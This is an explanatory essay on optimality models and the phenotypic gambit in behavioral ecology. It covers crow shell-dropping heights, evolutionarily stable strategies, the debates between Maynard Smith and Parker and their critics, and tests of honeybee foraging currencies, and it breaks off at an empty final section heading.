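# Optimality Models and the Phenotypic Gambit in Behavioral Ecology

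## What an optimality model is and how the method spread

An optimality model is a mathematical model that predicts an organism's trait by finding which available option would maximize a specified quantity within specified limits. Behavioral ecologists, who study how an animal's behavior serves its survival and reproduction, have used such models since the 1960s to predict what animals eat, how long they stay at a feeding site, how many eggs they lay and how they divide their offspring between sons and daughters. They usually build the model without knowing how the animals inherit the behavior. The biologist Alan Grafen called this step the phenotypic gambit, the bet that one can predict a trait as if the simplest genetic system controlled it.

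### Genes, phenotypes and fitness

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that affects how the offspring develop. Many genes come in several versions, called alleles. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. An individual with two identical alleles is a homozygote for that gene, and one with two different alleles is a heterozygote. Each parent passes on one of its two copies at random, so when two heterozygotes with the same pair of alleles mate, on average only half of their offspring are heterozygotes.

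An organism's phenotype is the set of its observable traits, as opposed to its genes. A crow's phenotype includes the length of its beak and the height from which it drops a shell. Fitness is an individual's expected contribution of offspring, or of gene copies, to later generations. Because fitness is an expectation, a well-built crow can have high fitness even if lightning kills it in its first year.

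Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in fitness because of inherited traits. The alleles behind the more successful phenotypes become more common over generations. Optimality modelers reason that if selection has had long enough to work, the behavior observed in the field should be close to the one that maximizes fitness, and a biologist can work out which behavior that is before making observations.

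### The parts of a model

Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, sorts the assumptions of an optimality model into three kinds. The modeler first chooses a decision variable, the aspect of behavior that the animal controls, such as the time it spends at a feeding site. The currency is the quantity that the modeler assumes the animal maximizes. In the standard foraging models, this is the long-term average rate of net energy intake (energy gained minus energy spent). The constraints are the limits that the modeler treats as fixed. Some are physical, such as the animal's inability to search for food and chew it at the same time. Others concern what the animal knows. In the standard models, the forager already knows how rich its habitat is and recognizes every type of prey on sight.

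The currency is a stand-in for fitness, so it is useful only if it tracks fitness closely. Energy gained per minute is a reasonable proxy when food is the main problem, but a poor one when the richest feeding site is also where a hawk hunts. Comparing a gram of food with a small chance of death requires a common scale. McNamara, Houston and Collins use reproductive value for this in *Optimality models in behavioural biology*. Reproductive value is roughly the number of descendants an individual in a given condition can still expect to leave.

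Modelers also assume, often without saying so, that variants of the behavior arose in the past, that offspring tended to resemble their parents in it, and that nothing in the genetics stopped the best variant from taking over. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, trace the focus on phenotypes to a belief that selection will overcome any genetic or developmental constraint on an important trait. On this view, feeding behavior and sex ratios affect reproductive success so directly that selection must have brought them to the best available value.

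"Optimal" therefore means only the best of the options the modeler listed, measured by the currency the modeler picked. Stephens disliked the phrase "optimal foraging" partly because readers could take it for a claim about the single best way to forage, which the theory does not make.

### A worked example: crows and whelks

Northwestern crows eat whelks, a kind of sea snail, and open them by flying up and dropping them on rock. In the late 1970s, according to Audubon magazine, the zoologist Reto Zach watched five pairs do this on Mandarte Island in Canada. Zach reported in *Selection and Dropping of Whelks By Northwestern Crows* that the crows took only the largest whelks, though smaller ones were just as palatable. On average they needed 4.36 drops per whelk, from a mean height of 5.23 m, and they seldom gave up before the shell broke.

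A crow climbs the least in total when it drops shells from an intermediate height, about 5 m. Dropping from lower down takes less effort per flight, but the crow has to repeat the flight many times. Dropping from very high breaks the shell almost at once but requires a long climb.

In the terms above, the decision variable is the height of the drop, h. The currency is the total upward flight needed to open one shell, which the crow should minimize. (It stands in for energy, which in turn stands in for fitness.) The constraints are the strength of the shell and the fact that every drop requires a new climb. If a shell needs N(h) drops on average from height h, the total climb is

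T(h) = h × N(h).

Suppose that each drop from height h breaks the shell with the same probability p(h), no matter how many times the crow has already dropped it. Then the average number of drops is N(h) = 1/p(h), and the average total climb is h/p(h). A higher drop reduces the total climb as long as a one percent increase in height raises the chance of breakage by more than one percent. At the best height, it raises that chance by exactly one percent.

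Finding the drop height that minimizes the total climb requires dropping shells. In a Pearson textbook exercise that uses the same mean drop height of 5.23 m, a researcher drops shells from several heights and counts the drops needed to break them. The total climb is lowest when shells are dropped from 5 m, where it comes to 30 m. The crows' mean drop height is about 23 cm above this predicted height.

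One good fit could be luck, but others can repeat Zach's test with different shells. Whiteley, Pritchard and Slater (1990), in *Strategies of mussel dropping by Carrion Crows Corvus c. corone*, did so on a Scottish estuary, where carrion crows drop mussels on the mussel beds, on sand and on the runway of a neighboring airfield. The researchers climbed a ladder and dropped mussels from 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 m onto concrete and onto a tray of mud and mussels, up to 20 times each. Every mussel dropped 8 m onto concrete broke the first time, for a total climb of 8 m. But the curve they drew by eye through their results is lowest at a drop of about 2.5 m, where the total climb is only about 3.3 m. On the softer tray, the best height was about 5 m and the total climb 17.6 m. The model thus predicts different heights for different surfaces, which is a harder test than predicting a single height.

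| Prey and surface | Height that minimizes total climb | Height the crows used |
|---|---|---|
| Whelks on rock | 5 m | 5.23 m |
| Mussels on concrete | about 2.5 m | about 2–3 m (a rough estimate) |
| Mussels on a mussel bed | about 5 m | 4.3 m |
| Mussels on sand | above 5 m | 5.1 m |

Whiteley and colleagues also checked the assumption about p(h). In a series of drops from 1 m, a mussel's chance of breaking on the next drop did not depend on how many drops it had already survived. A crow that had reason to drop a shell once therefore has just as much reason to drop it again if it doesn't break. Consistent with this, only two of the 44 crows that the observers followed on the mussel bed gave up. One crow dropped the same mussel 17 times.

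Simple optimality models rarely do much better than this. However, the crows on the mussel bed dropped mussels from slightly too low, and Whiteley and colleagues suggest that they were guarding against loss and theft, since a high drop leaves the mussel unattended for longer. Lone crows dropped from 4.6 m on average, while crows with at least five other birds nearby dropped from 2.2 m. A model whose only currency is climbing does not include neighbors, so it cannot predict that difference.

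The second complication concerns the currency. *Mussel dropping by Carrion and Hooded crows* (Davenport, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2014) calculated that a hooded crow lifting a medium-sized mussel to 5 m spends 0.3 percent of the energy it will get from eating it. By that figure, even the 17.6 m of climbing on a mussel bed would take only about one percent of that energy. Adult crows dropped mussels from 4.7 to 4.8 m, close to the lowest height that broke every shell on the first drop (4 to 4.8 m in the experiments). Davenport and colleagues conclude that the strength of the shell sets the height, and that the crow gains by saving time and by scattering less food for thieves to pick up. So two different currencies, total climb and a sure break on the first drop, both lead to a height near 5 m. A close fit is therefore much stronger evidence that the behavior serves the animal well than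 it is about which benefit shaped the behavior.

The model does not cover the crows' genes or how a crow comes to drop from 5 m rather than 10, and its users regard that as an advantage. The model also does not explain why young hooded crows did poorly. They dropped mussels on gravelly mud from an average of 6.1 m, and none of the shells broke on the first drop. Perhaps crows learn the right height, or perhaps the adults keep the young away from the good sites.

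### When the best behavior depends on what others do

The best height for a lone crow does not depend on the heights that other crows choose, but for many behaviors the best option depends on what others do. Whether a crow benefits from fighting over a cracked mussel, for example, depends on how many of its rivals fight, so there is no single best option to compute. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, for such cases in 1973. An ESS is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once the population has adopted it.

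Write E(A, B) for the payoff, in fitness, to an individual that plays A against an opponent that plays B. A strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of two conditions holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that a rare J does worse than the majority; or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that J does equally well while it is rare but worse once it starts to meet itself.

The standard illustration is a contest over food worth 2 units of fitness. When two fighters meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4 through injury, an average of −1. When a fighter meets a yielder, the fighter gets 2 and the yielder gets nothing. Two yielders get 1 each on average. Fighters can invade a population of yielders, because a rare fighter gets 2 while the others get 1. Yielders can also invade a population of fighters, because a rare yielder gets 0 while the others average −1. The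 ESS is to fight half the time. Against opponents that do this, fighting and yielding both average 0.5, so no alternative does better.

If every bird always yielded, each would earn 1, twice as much as at the ESS. Selection in such contests does not necessarily favor behavior that is good for the population, or even for its average member. An ESS model still has a decision variable, a currency and constraints, but the modeler looks for a stable strategy instead of a maximum.

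### From Lack to the textbooks

The British ornithologist David Lack argued in the 1940s that birds lay the number of eggs from which the parents can raise the most young. His optimality argument used very little algebra. Algebraic models followed in 1966, when *The American Naturalist* printed two papers back to back, as Green recounts in *The Future of Optimal Foraging Theory*. In one, Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka asked how an optimal choice of prey and feeding place would affect the range of resources that a species uses. In the other, J. Merritt Emlen wrote an explicit mathematical model of diet. All three ecologists wanted to use feeding behavior to answer ecological questions.

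Their successors became interested in the behavior for its own sake. In 1976 Eric Charnov published a model of prey choice and also the marginal value theorem, the rule that a forager should leave a patch when its intake there falls to the average for the habitat. In 1977 Graham Pyke, Ronald Pulliam and Charnov published a review that set out the problems facing a forager: which prey to take, which patches to search, how long to stay and how to move. The first edition of *Behavioural Ecology*, edited by John Krebs and Nicholas Davies, came out in 1978 and helped to define the new field. Green puts the heyday of the theory between about 1976 and 1986, when Stephens and Krebs published *Foraging Theory*. They chose that title after a colleague noticed that audiences turned hostile at the words "optimal foraging" but not at "foraging theory".

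Biologists borrowed much of the method from engineering and economics. Engineers already designed structures and control systems by maximizing an objective under constraints, and biologists later adopted their technique of dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of decisions over time. Economists supplied marginal reasoning, game theory and the idea of opportunity cost. Whiteley and colleagues encountered opportunity cost in their work on the airfield. They estimated that a crow used about 5 kilojoules flying to the runway and back and gained about 22 from the mussel, but the value of the trip also depended on what else the crow could have found to eat in the same time. Biologists replaced utility with fitness and deliberate choice with selection, so a crow does not have to do the calculation if selection has already removed the crows that behaved otherwise.

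Field biologists had practical reasons to adopt this approach. They could watch what an animal did and measure what it gained, but for almost any wild species nobody knew which genes affected foraging. They could test a model that left out genes with simple equipment, such as a ladder and a supply of mussels. The models also led them to ask more precise questions. According to Stephens, ecologists before foraging theory mainly argued about whether animals fed selectively at all. The models predicted which items an animal should take and in what order of preference.

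By 1990 the results were in dispute. Stephens and Krebs had tabulated 125 studies and found only 11 that unambiguously fit quantitative predictions, which specify the size of an effect. About 64 percent of the studies had not set out to test such predictions, so a fairer success rate may be nearer one in four, which is still not high. Qualitative predictions, which specify only the direction of an effect, had done far better. Stephens concluded only that foragers tend to choose options that yield more food in less time. In reviews published in a single 1987 volume, Thomas Schoener thought that tests had verified the theory often enough to justify more work, while Russell Gray judged optimality models a dismal failure.

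Interest in foraging theory was already fading by then. In 2007, Green found that far more papers used the phrase "foraging behavior" than "optimal foraging" or "foraging theory", and remarked that the ideas being tested "were not very interesting in themselves". Meanwhile, the theory's underlying assumption had become routine. Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, quotes textbooks from 1992 and 1998 that assume natural selection maximizes fitness within constraints.

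There is a long dispute over whether biologists can rely on that premise and predict behavior from what selection favors, while ignoring the genes and mechanisms that produce the behavior. Selection acts on phenotypes, but parents pass on genes, so even when heterozygotes are the fittest individuals, a population cannot consist of heterozygotes alone. An animal's nervous system also relies on habits and rules of thumb, which may serve it well in one setting and badly in another.

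## The defense by Maynard Smith and Parker

In the late 1970s the geneticist Richard Lewontin objected that biologists could rescue any failed optimality model by thinking up another advantage. John Maynard Smith, who had worked as an aircraft engineer before helping to introduce the ESS, replied in a 1978 review, *Optimization Theory in Evolution*. He and the zoologist Geoffrey Parker, who had studied mating in dung flies, published a second defense, *Optimality Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, in *Nature* in 1990.

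### What a test examines

Maynard Smith held that every optimality model makes assumptions about constraints, currency and heredity. The details of heredity often don't affect a model's predictions, but a sex ratio model can predict a different ratio if the offspring's genes control it instead of the mother's.

His central claim was that a test never examines whether nature optimizes. It examines the specific hypotheses about currency, constraints and heredity. The logic is easiest to see with the premises written out:

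adaptation + currency + constraints + heredity → prediction

If the prediction fails, at least one premise is false, but we cannot tell which from the failure alone. Maynard Smith kept the first premise fixed and looked for the mistake among the other three. The researchers who watched carrion crows reasoned this way when they attributed the birds' low drops to the risk of theft rather than to a failure of selection.

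A model used this way helps biologists find out what matters to an animal. They can also check its assumptions directly, for instance by dropping mussels from a ladder. Other defenders took the same position, including John Krebs and colleagues, who wrote in a 1983 review quoted by Orzack and Sober that optimality models "do not test the proposition that animals are optimal".

### Three models that were partly right

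Few models fail completely. Maynard Smith was more concerned with those that get something right and something wrong, and he discussed three.

In 1956 Maynard Smith and the paleontologist Robert Savage analyzed how a mammal of a given build should move its legs. If selection favors saving energy, an animal should use the gait that takes the least energy at each speed, and so it should change gait as it speeds up, as horses do when they go from a walk to a trot to a gallop. Energy use was harder to predict. If muscles had to supply all the energy for every bounce, fast running should take far more energy than slow running. Yet physiologists reported in 1973 that a kangaroo on a treadmill uses hardly any more oxygen as it hops faster. Its tendons stretch on landing and recoil at takeoff, returning more than 90 percent of the energy stored in them. The mistake is in the model's constraints,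 so the modeler can correct it by giving the legs springs and keep energy spent as the currency.

The second model, by Gordon Orians and Nolan Pearson, concerns birds that carry food to a nest. A parent with several insects in its beak has trouble picking up the next one, so each addition to the load takes longer than the last. Suppose that the first insect takes 2 seconds to collect, the second 4, the third 6 and so on. A load of n insects then takes n(n + 1) seconds. If the round trip to the nest takes T seconds, the parent delivers food at the rate

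R = n / (T + n(n + 1)).

The best load is three insects for a 10-second trip and six for a 40-second trip. The parent should therefore bring back larger loads from farther away, because a small load provides little food for the time a long flight takes.

*Central place foraging in the wheatear Oenanthe oenanthe* later tested this with wheatears feeding their young in Sweden. The researchers offered maggots in patches of ten plastic cups, equally rich but at different distances from the nest. The birds took more prey from the more distant patches. In the one bird measured, handling time rose with the number of prey already in the beak, as the model requires.

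Maynard Smith's difficulty was that a model can correctly predict that loads grow with distance but still get their size wrong. In the example above, a parent on the 40-second trip that brings five insects instead of six loses only about 2 percent of its delivery rate. Even a slight benefit from getting home sooner, such as a better chance of driving a predator from the nest, would make the smaller load the better choice. A modeler may add that benefit to the currency. But because a small departure lowers the delivery rate so little, many different additions could account for it, and the modeler needs some way to choose among them.

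The third case is Harris's sparrow, which winters in flocks in the central United States. The birds' crowns and throats range from pale to nearly black, and darker birds usually displace paler ones at food. Sievert Rohwer proposed in 1975 that the plumage signals status, so that birds can settle who gives way without harmful fights. According to *Social Status Signaling* (1979), Rohwer tested the species and concluded that the plumage does signal status, though Shields pointed out serious problems with that work in a 1977 critique.

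The proposal must also deal with cheating, because if black feathers were enough to win food, any pale bird that grew them would gain, and the signal would soon be worthless. The simplest signaling model therefore predicts that a pale bird will rise in rank if someone dyes it black. When Rohwer tried this, the dyed birds did not rise, and other sparrows persecuted them. Adding a penalty for birds whose behavior does not match their plumage repairs the model. If the penalty is large enough, a rare cheat does worse than an honest bird, and honest signaling can be an ESS.

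### The rule for repairs

Maynard Smith allowed modelers to change a model after it failed, but not to count the same data as confirmation of the new version. The modeler chose the change because it fits those data, so the fit is no longer evidence, and the revised model has to predict other observations.

In the sparrow work, for example, the attacks on dyed birds suggested that behavior has to back up plumage, so those attacks could not also confirm that idea. In 1978 Rohwer and a colleague reported a further test using testosterone, which makes the birds more aggressive. Birds that received the hormone but kept their pale plumage did not gain status, while birds that received both hormone and dye did. These results supported the revised model, which the experiment could have contradicted.

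Astronomers have followed the same rule. Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's laws, and in the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. He had used the orbit of Uranus to calculate where the planet must be, so the orbit could not also confirm that the planet existed. Independent evidence came in 1846, when astronomers saw Neptune through a telescope close to the predicted place. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but that planet does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory of gravity. Keeping the general theory fixed is a sensible way to look for missing details, but it can also lead researchers to look for details that don't exist.

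### Why evolutionary lag is the hardest problem

Because selection takes generations, an animal's surroundings can change faster than the population adapts, and its behavior may then suit conditions that no longer exist. For example, a hedgehog curls into a ball in front of a car, although this defense works against foxes and not cars. This mismatch is called evolutionary lag, and Maynard Smith considered it the most serious obstacle to testing optimality models.

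When a model fails, biologists can usually investigate explanations other than lag by studying living animals. They can measure how much energy a tendon returns or how often predators visit a nest, and they can use breeding experiments to look for genetic limits, such as a lack of genetic variance or pleiotropy (one gene affecting several traits). But lag depends on a past environment, which they often cannot observe. If they can assume any past environment, they can explain away any misfit. Where lag is common, even a model with the right currency and constraints will fail, because the modeler has measured the present environment, while selection shaped the animals in an earlier one.

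Maynard Smith would therefore let biologists invoke lag only when they had independent evidence that the environment had changed, as it may have for gannets, which lay one egg but can raise two chicks. The change must also be one that could have produced the behavior. The arrival of a hunter on an island might explain why the birds there are too tame, but not why they lay too few eggs. The best support for lag would be a model that correctly predicts the present behavior from the old conditions.

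### From question to test

Parker and Maynard Smith set out the method as a sequence of steps in their 1990 paper. Parker's earlier research on yellow dung flies illustrates it well. Males wait around fresh cowpats for females that come to lay eggs. A female may mate with several males, and the last one fertilizes most of her eggs.

1. **Ask a definite question.** Parker wanted to know why a male copulates for about 36 minutes, when a longer mating would fertilize more of the eggs.
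2. **List the possible strategies.** Here they are the different lengths of time for which a male could copulate.
3. **Choose a currency and work out how it depends on the strategy.** Parker used the number of eggs fertilized per minute. To find how the male's share grows with time, he mated females to two males, one of which he had sterilized with radiation, and counted the eggs that hatched. Each extra minute added less than the one before.
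4. **Find the best strategy, or the ESS.** A male dung fly needs about 156 minutes to find a new female and to guard her while she lays. Given that delay, the best copulation time comes to about 41 minutes.
5. **Compare the prediction with what the animals do.** If the fit is poor, the modeler goes back to the assumptions.

The prediction of 41 minutes is close to the observed 36, and the calculation did not guarantee this match, because Parker had measured the fertilization curve and the delay separately. The five-minute gap still needs an explanation, and modelers have to test any explanation on other data.

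How closely a model's predictions should fit the data depends on the kind of model. Parker and Maynard Smith distinguished general models, which leave out the details of particular species to predict trends, from specific models, whose quantities a biologist can measure in one species. The general form of the Orians-Pearson model predicts only that loads increase with distance, so a qualitative test is appropriate. A specific model such as Parker's predicts a number, which should match the measured value.

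Modelers have often been vague about how closely a model's predictions must match the data. Orzack and Sober cited conflicting judgments of one data set, which compared a parasitic wasp's sex ratios with the predictions of an ESS model. According to one book, the wasps met the predictions "with incredible precision", while another author saw "a great deal of scatter". Orzack and Sober argued that neither judgment means much unless the researcher decides beforehand how large a discrepancy would count against the model.

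They also ask for data on individuals, since an average can match a prediction that no single animal fits. One of the few studies to meet both standards concerned digger wasps. A female either digs a nest or enters one that another female has dug, and she makes this choice about a dozen times in her six-week life. Jane Brockmann, Richard Dawkins and Alan Grafen built an ESS model of the mix of digging and entering. In New Hampshire the observed mix did not differ significantly from the predicted one, and individual females did not differ significantly from one another, though with only a dozen choices each, only a large difference would have shown up. In Michigan the researchers reported that they could not reconcile the model with the data, so supporters of the method do sometimes report that their own models have failed.

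### What the defense takes for granted

The Michigan result counted against a particular model of nesting. On the view Maynard Smith defended, neither it nor any other single failure would count against the idea that wasps are well adapted. The defense therefore assumes adaptation without establishing it. Parker and Maynard Smith accepted this, saying that the purpose of the models is to improve our understanding of adaptations, not to demonstrate that selection produces optimal solutions.

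Maynard Smith also accepted that the models would be useless if organisms were not well adapted. He thought they were, for reasons that did not depend on the models. Naturalists had long noticed how well the parts of an animal or plant serve it, and theologians had used this close fit as evidence of a creator. Darwin had to explain the fit but did not need to show that it existed. Maynard Smith did not assume that everything is adaptive, and was prepared to believe that selection has little to do with many differences between molecules.

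This is reasonable support for the belief that eyes and wings are good at what they do, but much weaker support for the belief that a bird brings home exactly the best number of insects. The second belief also requires selection to have outweighed influences such as drift (random change in how common an allele is), as *Optimality Explanations* notes. Orzack and Sober separate the two beliefs by distinguishing selection as an important cause of a trait from selection as a sufficient explanation of it, in which case the trait is the best available and a modeler can ignore everything else. A model that predicts the direction of an effect but not its size supports only the weaker claim, that selection was an important cause. Orzack and Sober want biologists to treat a trait's optimality as a possible conclusion of a test, not a premise.

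The philosophical paper *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* argues for separating the method from the stronger claim altogether. A model can describe what selection favors even when other influences on a trait are also important. This separation makes the method easier to defend but weakens its predictions. A biologist who wants to predict what an animal will do, and not only what selection favors, still has to assume that the other influences are small.

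## The objection that the models cannot fail

Because Maynard Smith and Parker did not count a failed prediction as evidence against adaptation, their critics concluded that a successful prediction could not be evidence for it. On this view, a biologist can keep trying optimality models until one fits, and so will eventually find that the animal is optimal at something.

### One adaptive story after another

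The best-known version of the objection comes from Lewontin and the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Their 1979 paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, criticized biologists for dividing an organism into separate traits and proposing an advantage for each. When a trait was imperfect, biologists explained the imperfection as a compromise with some other need, so it too became a product of adaptation. The title compares them to Dr. Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who can always find a reason why this is the best of all possible worlds. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Those in St. Mark's in Venice contain mosaics that fit them beautifully, but the spaces exist because of the arches, not to hold the mosaics.

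One of the paper's examples shows how researchers can respond to a failed replication with another adaptive explanation. In 1976 David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident males were away, once before the females laid and twice afterward. The returning males were most aggressive toward both the stuffed bird and their mates the first time. Barash reasoned that a male has the most to lose from a rival before there are eggs in the nest. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have got used to the stuffed bird. Other researchers then repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, and those males never turned on their mates. The researchers still proposed an adaptive explanation, suggesting that an eastern male might not drive his mate off because he cannot easily replace her.

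That explanation may be right. Gould and Lewontin objected that when one adaptive story failed, researchers only looked for another, and never for a different kind of explanation, such as chance or a constraint on how the animal develops. They did not claim that the replacement stories were false. Queller (1995), who defended the study of adaptation, called their paper "a rhetorical masterpiece" and thought that other biologists had already answered its arguments.

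Many of the adaptive stories that Gould and Lewontin criticized made no numerical predictions. An optimality model usually does, so it is easier to see when the model is wrong. But the modeler still chooses what to change when a prediction fails.

### Eight reasons and a reply

Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, raised this objection to optimal foraging models. They ranked their reasons by importance and argued each one as if the more important ones had failed. In the same issue, Stearns and Schmid-Hempel (1987), in *Evolutionary Insights Should Not Be Wasted*, replied that they could agree only with points near the end of the list.

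Pierce and Ollason began by asking what selection maximizes. Selection favors total reproduction, and feeding is only one contribution to it. A model that assumes animals maximize their feeding rate therefore works only if feeding is independent of everything else the animal does. For example, eating faster must never make the animal easier for a hawk to catch. Animals in danger sometimes feed more slowly than they could. A modeler can respond by redefining the activity as "foraging while avoiding predators", but only because the animals' behavior suggested it. Pierce and Ollason concluded that biologists cannot identify independent activities in advance. This leaves only the claim that selection maximizes reproduction, which they regarded as empty because the fittest animals are by definition those that reproduce most.

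Stearns and Schmid-Hempel recognized this as the old complaint that "survival of the fittest" is circular. They replied that fitness has an exact meaning in any particular model. In population genetics, for example, it is the measure of reproductive success that best predicts changes in gene frequencies, and such predictions can be wrong. They accepted that the deepest axioms of evolutionary theory are circular, but said the same is true of every science. Their reply deals with the charge of circularity better than with the charge that feeding is not a separate activity. Modelers can meet the second charge by measuring food and danger on one scale, such as reproductive value, but they then have to estimate how much a given risk of death reduces that value.

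Pierce and Ollason also denied that evolution solves problems in the way an engineer does. The ancestors of the vertebrate eye were useful at every stage, but not always for the same thing, so there was never a fixed problem for selection to solve. Even if there were, an animal might never reach the solution, because its environment keeps changing and the necessary genetic variants may not exist. An animal that has to learn the solution may never reach it either, because in the published models of how a forager could learn when to leave a patch, reaching the optimal behavior would take an infinite time.

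Stearns and Schmid-Hempel called this an attack on a straw man, because modelers had a much more sophisticated idea of constraints than their critics acknowledged. A model of present behavior requires selection to have favored the best available variant for long enough, but it does not require an organ's function to have stayed the same for millions of years. Pierce and Ollason were right that modelers seldom check whether selection has acted this way.

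### Why every choice is optimal at something

The objection most relevant to testing is that a biologist can always find, after the fact, some function for which the observed behavior is optimal. For example, a bird might choose among three feeding sites. The first three columns of figures show a researcher's measurements, and the last two show possible currencies.

| Site | Energy gained | Energy spent | Minutes | Net energy per minute | Net energy per unit spent |
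|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 30 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| C | 12 | 4 | 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Suppose the bird feeds at B. It gets the most net energy per minute there, (30 − 5)/10 = 2.5, and the most net energy per unit of energy it uses, (30 − 5)/5 = 5. The choice is optimal under both currencies, so this choice gives no reason to prefer one currency to the other.

If the bird had gone to A instead, the modeler could say that it maximizes its total food intake. If it had gone to C, the modeler could say that it minimizes the time it spends in view of hawks. Even more choices would fit the hypothesis that the bird only needs to do well enough, which biologists call satisficing.

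A modeler can construct a currency that makes any given behavior optimal. If a bird stays at a site for 12 minutes, the quantity −(t − 12)², where t is the length of the stay in minutes, has its maximum at 12. Nobody would propose this quantity as a stand-in for fitness, but it shows that the existence of a fitting currency is no evidence that the behavior maximizes fitness.

Pierce and Ollason thought modelers have the same freedom when they describe the animal's surroundings. The marginal value theorem, for instance, assumes that food comes in distinct patches, but most real patches probably have blurred edges. A researcher has to decide which features matter to the animal, and Pierce and Ollason believed that only the animal's behavior can reveal them. If so, a researcher could make any hypothesis fit by adjusting what the animal is supposed to notice.

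Stearns and Schmid-Hempel replied that the critics misread the logic of optimization theory and of science in general. Any theory needs additional assumptions before it predicts anything, and a determined defender can change those assumptions, as Le Verrier did to save Newton's laws. The critics' argument therefore applies to scientific theories generally and gives no reason to reject optimality models in particular.

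The objection also overlooks the difference between choosing a currency before a test and choosing it afterward. Suppose the researcher adds a site D, where the bird gains 50 units and spends 15 in 10 minutes. D yields a net 3.5 units per minute, more than B, but only about 2.3 per unit spent, less than B. A bird that maximizes net energy per minute should now move to D, and one that maximizes net energy per unit spent should stay at B. Whichever it does, one of the two hypotheses fails. Someone could still invent a third currency, but it would need its own test.

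### Where the two sides agreed

The last few of the eight reasons concern what researchers had done. Stearns and Schmid-Hempel conceded that there were problems here, though not new ones. Some experimenters had tested models of random search on animals that search systematically. Others had tested predictions that rival models also make. Many looked for agreement with a model, which is easier to find with poor data because a small, noisy sample will rarely differ significantly from any prediction.

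Pierce and Ollason also found repairs that nobody had tested. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Cowie, great tits stayed in each patch longer than predicted. Cowie then allowed for the different amounts of energy the birds used in traveling and searching, and the new predictions did not differ significantly from the data. Pierce and Ollason said he should have measured those amounts, and by Maynard Smith's rule on repairs, the better fit was indeed not yet evidence. Pierce and Ollason compared such repairs to the extra circles that astronomers once added to planetary orbits around the earth, which improved the predictions of a model that was wrong.

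They also concluded that no optimality model of foraging had any evidence in its favor, and that defending the models as a useful guide to research was "simply an excuse for failure". This is too strong. Orzack and Sober, who were strict about evidence, valued the models for working out what an animal should do in given circumstances, whether or not the animal does it, and cited Stearns and Schmid-Hempel in support.

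### Two currencies for a honeybee

Paul Schmid-Hempel had already taken part in an experiment that compared two currencies. Honeybees carry nectar to the hive in a pouch called the crop, and they often leave a food source with the crop partly full, even when the source is not running out. The usual models did not predict this. If the next flower is as good as the last and the extra load doesn't make flying harder, a bee would deliver food fastest by filling its crop before flying home.

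Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, added the cost of carrying the load. A heavier bee uses more energy in flight, so each flight between flowers costs slightly more than the one before. They then compared two currencies:

- delivery rate = (G − C)/T
- efficiency = (G − C)/C

Here G is the energy in the nectar the bee collects on one trip, C is the energy the bee spends, and T is the time the trip takes. Both C and T include the flights to and from the hive and the stay inside it.

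The researchers trained marked bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 m from the hive. Each flower held one microliter of sugar solution, containing about 10 joules of energy, and the researchers refilled it after every visit. They used a sliding cover to control how long a bee had to fly before it could land on the next flower. Each of the 12 bees had a different average delay, from about 4 to 50 seconds. They watched eight trips per bee and analyzed the last four.

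The two currencies predict very different loads. For a delay of 20 seconds and average values for everything else, the best number of flowers is 55 for delivery rate, which is a full crop, and 19 for efficiency. The researchers' formulas give roughly these values for the two loads:

| Flowers visited | Net energy delivered per second | Net energy per unit spent |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.20 joules | 9.9 |
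| 55 | 0.245 joules | 8.7 |

The reason is that the fixed part of a trip takes a lot of time but little energy. The flights to and from the hive and the stay inside take about 280 seconds in all, so a bee delivers food faster if it spreads that time over many flowers. They use only about 2.5 joules with an empty crop. After a few flowers, this fixed energy use hardly matters, and the increasing energy needed to carry nectar starts to reduce efficiency. A bee that filled its crop would deliver nearly a quarter more energy per second but about an eighth less per joule spent.

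Schmid-Hempel and colleagues made a separate prediction for each bee from its own flight, feeding and hive times. The bees' loads differed significantly from those predicted by the rate model (t = 8.54, P < 0.001) but not from those predicted by the efficiency model (t = 0.43). A nonsignificant difference in only 12 bees is weak evidence for the efficiency model by itself, but the same sample was large enough to reject the rate model. The efficiency model also fit better than the rate model when the researchers doubled or halved the assumed energy costs. However, the bees adjusted their loads less than the efficiency model predicted, visiting only about 6.6 more flowers where it predicted ten more.

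The researchers suggested that bees maximize efficiency because a worker can do only a limited amount of flying before its flight metabolism deteriorates and it can no longer forage. Under that limit, the worker that gains the most energy for each joule it spends brings home the most food in its life. In *Central-place foraging in honey bees*, Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel (1986) admitted that this explanation was post hoc, so they tested the two currencies on data that Josué Núñez had collected separately, with food sources 100 to 2,000 m from the hive.

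Núñez's bees carried more when the source was farther away or gave nectar faster. Both currencies predict these trends, so a qualitative test would have supported both. The rate model matches the actual loads only if carrying nectar takes more energy than physiological measurements allow, while the efficiency model matches them with a plausible value. This is a better test than the first because the currency came from other data, but Kacelnik and colleagues still chose the exact energy value that gave the best fit. At distances up to 600 m, the bees also did not fill their crops at high nectar flows, although the efficiency model predicts that they should.

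Later results are mixed. *Effect of Ambient Temperature on Crop Loading* reports that efficiency again explained the loads better than delivery rate in a heated flight room. But *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports that among bees carrying the same weight, those at richer sources used energy faster. If the weight a bee carries does not determine how much energy it uses, the efficiency model no longer explains why the bee should leave early. Higginson and Gilbert (2004) observed that recent work on foraging bees had usually assumed efficiency to be the currency, so biologists can reject one currency in a fair test and then stop testing its replacement.

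### A test of adaptationism

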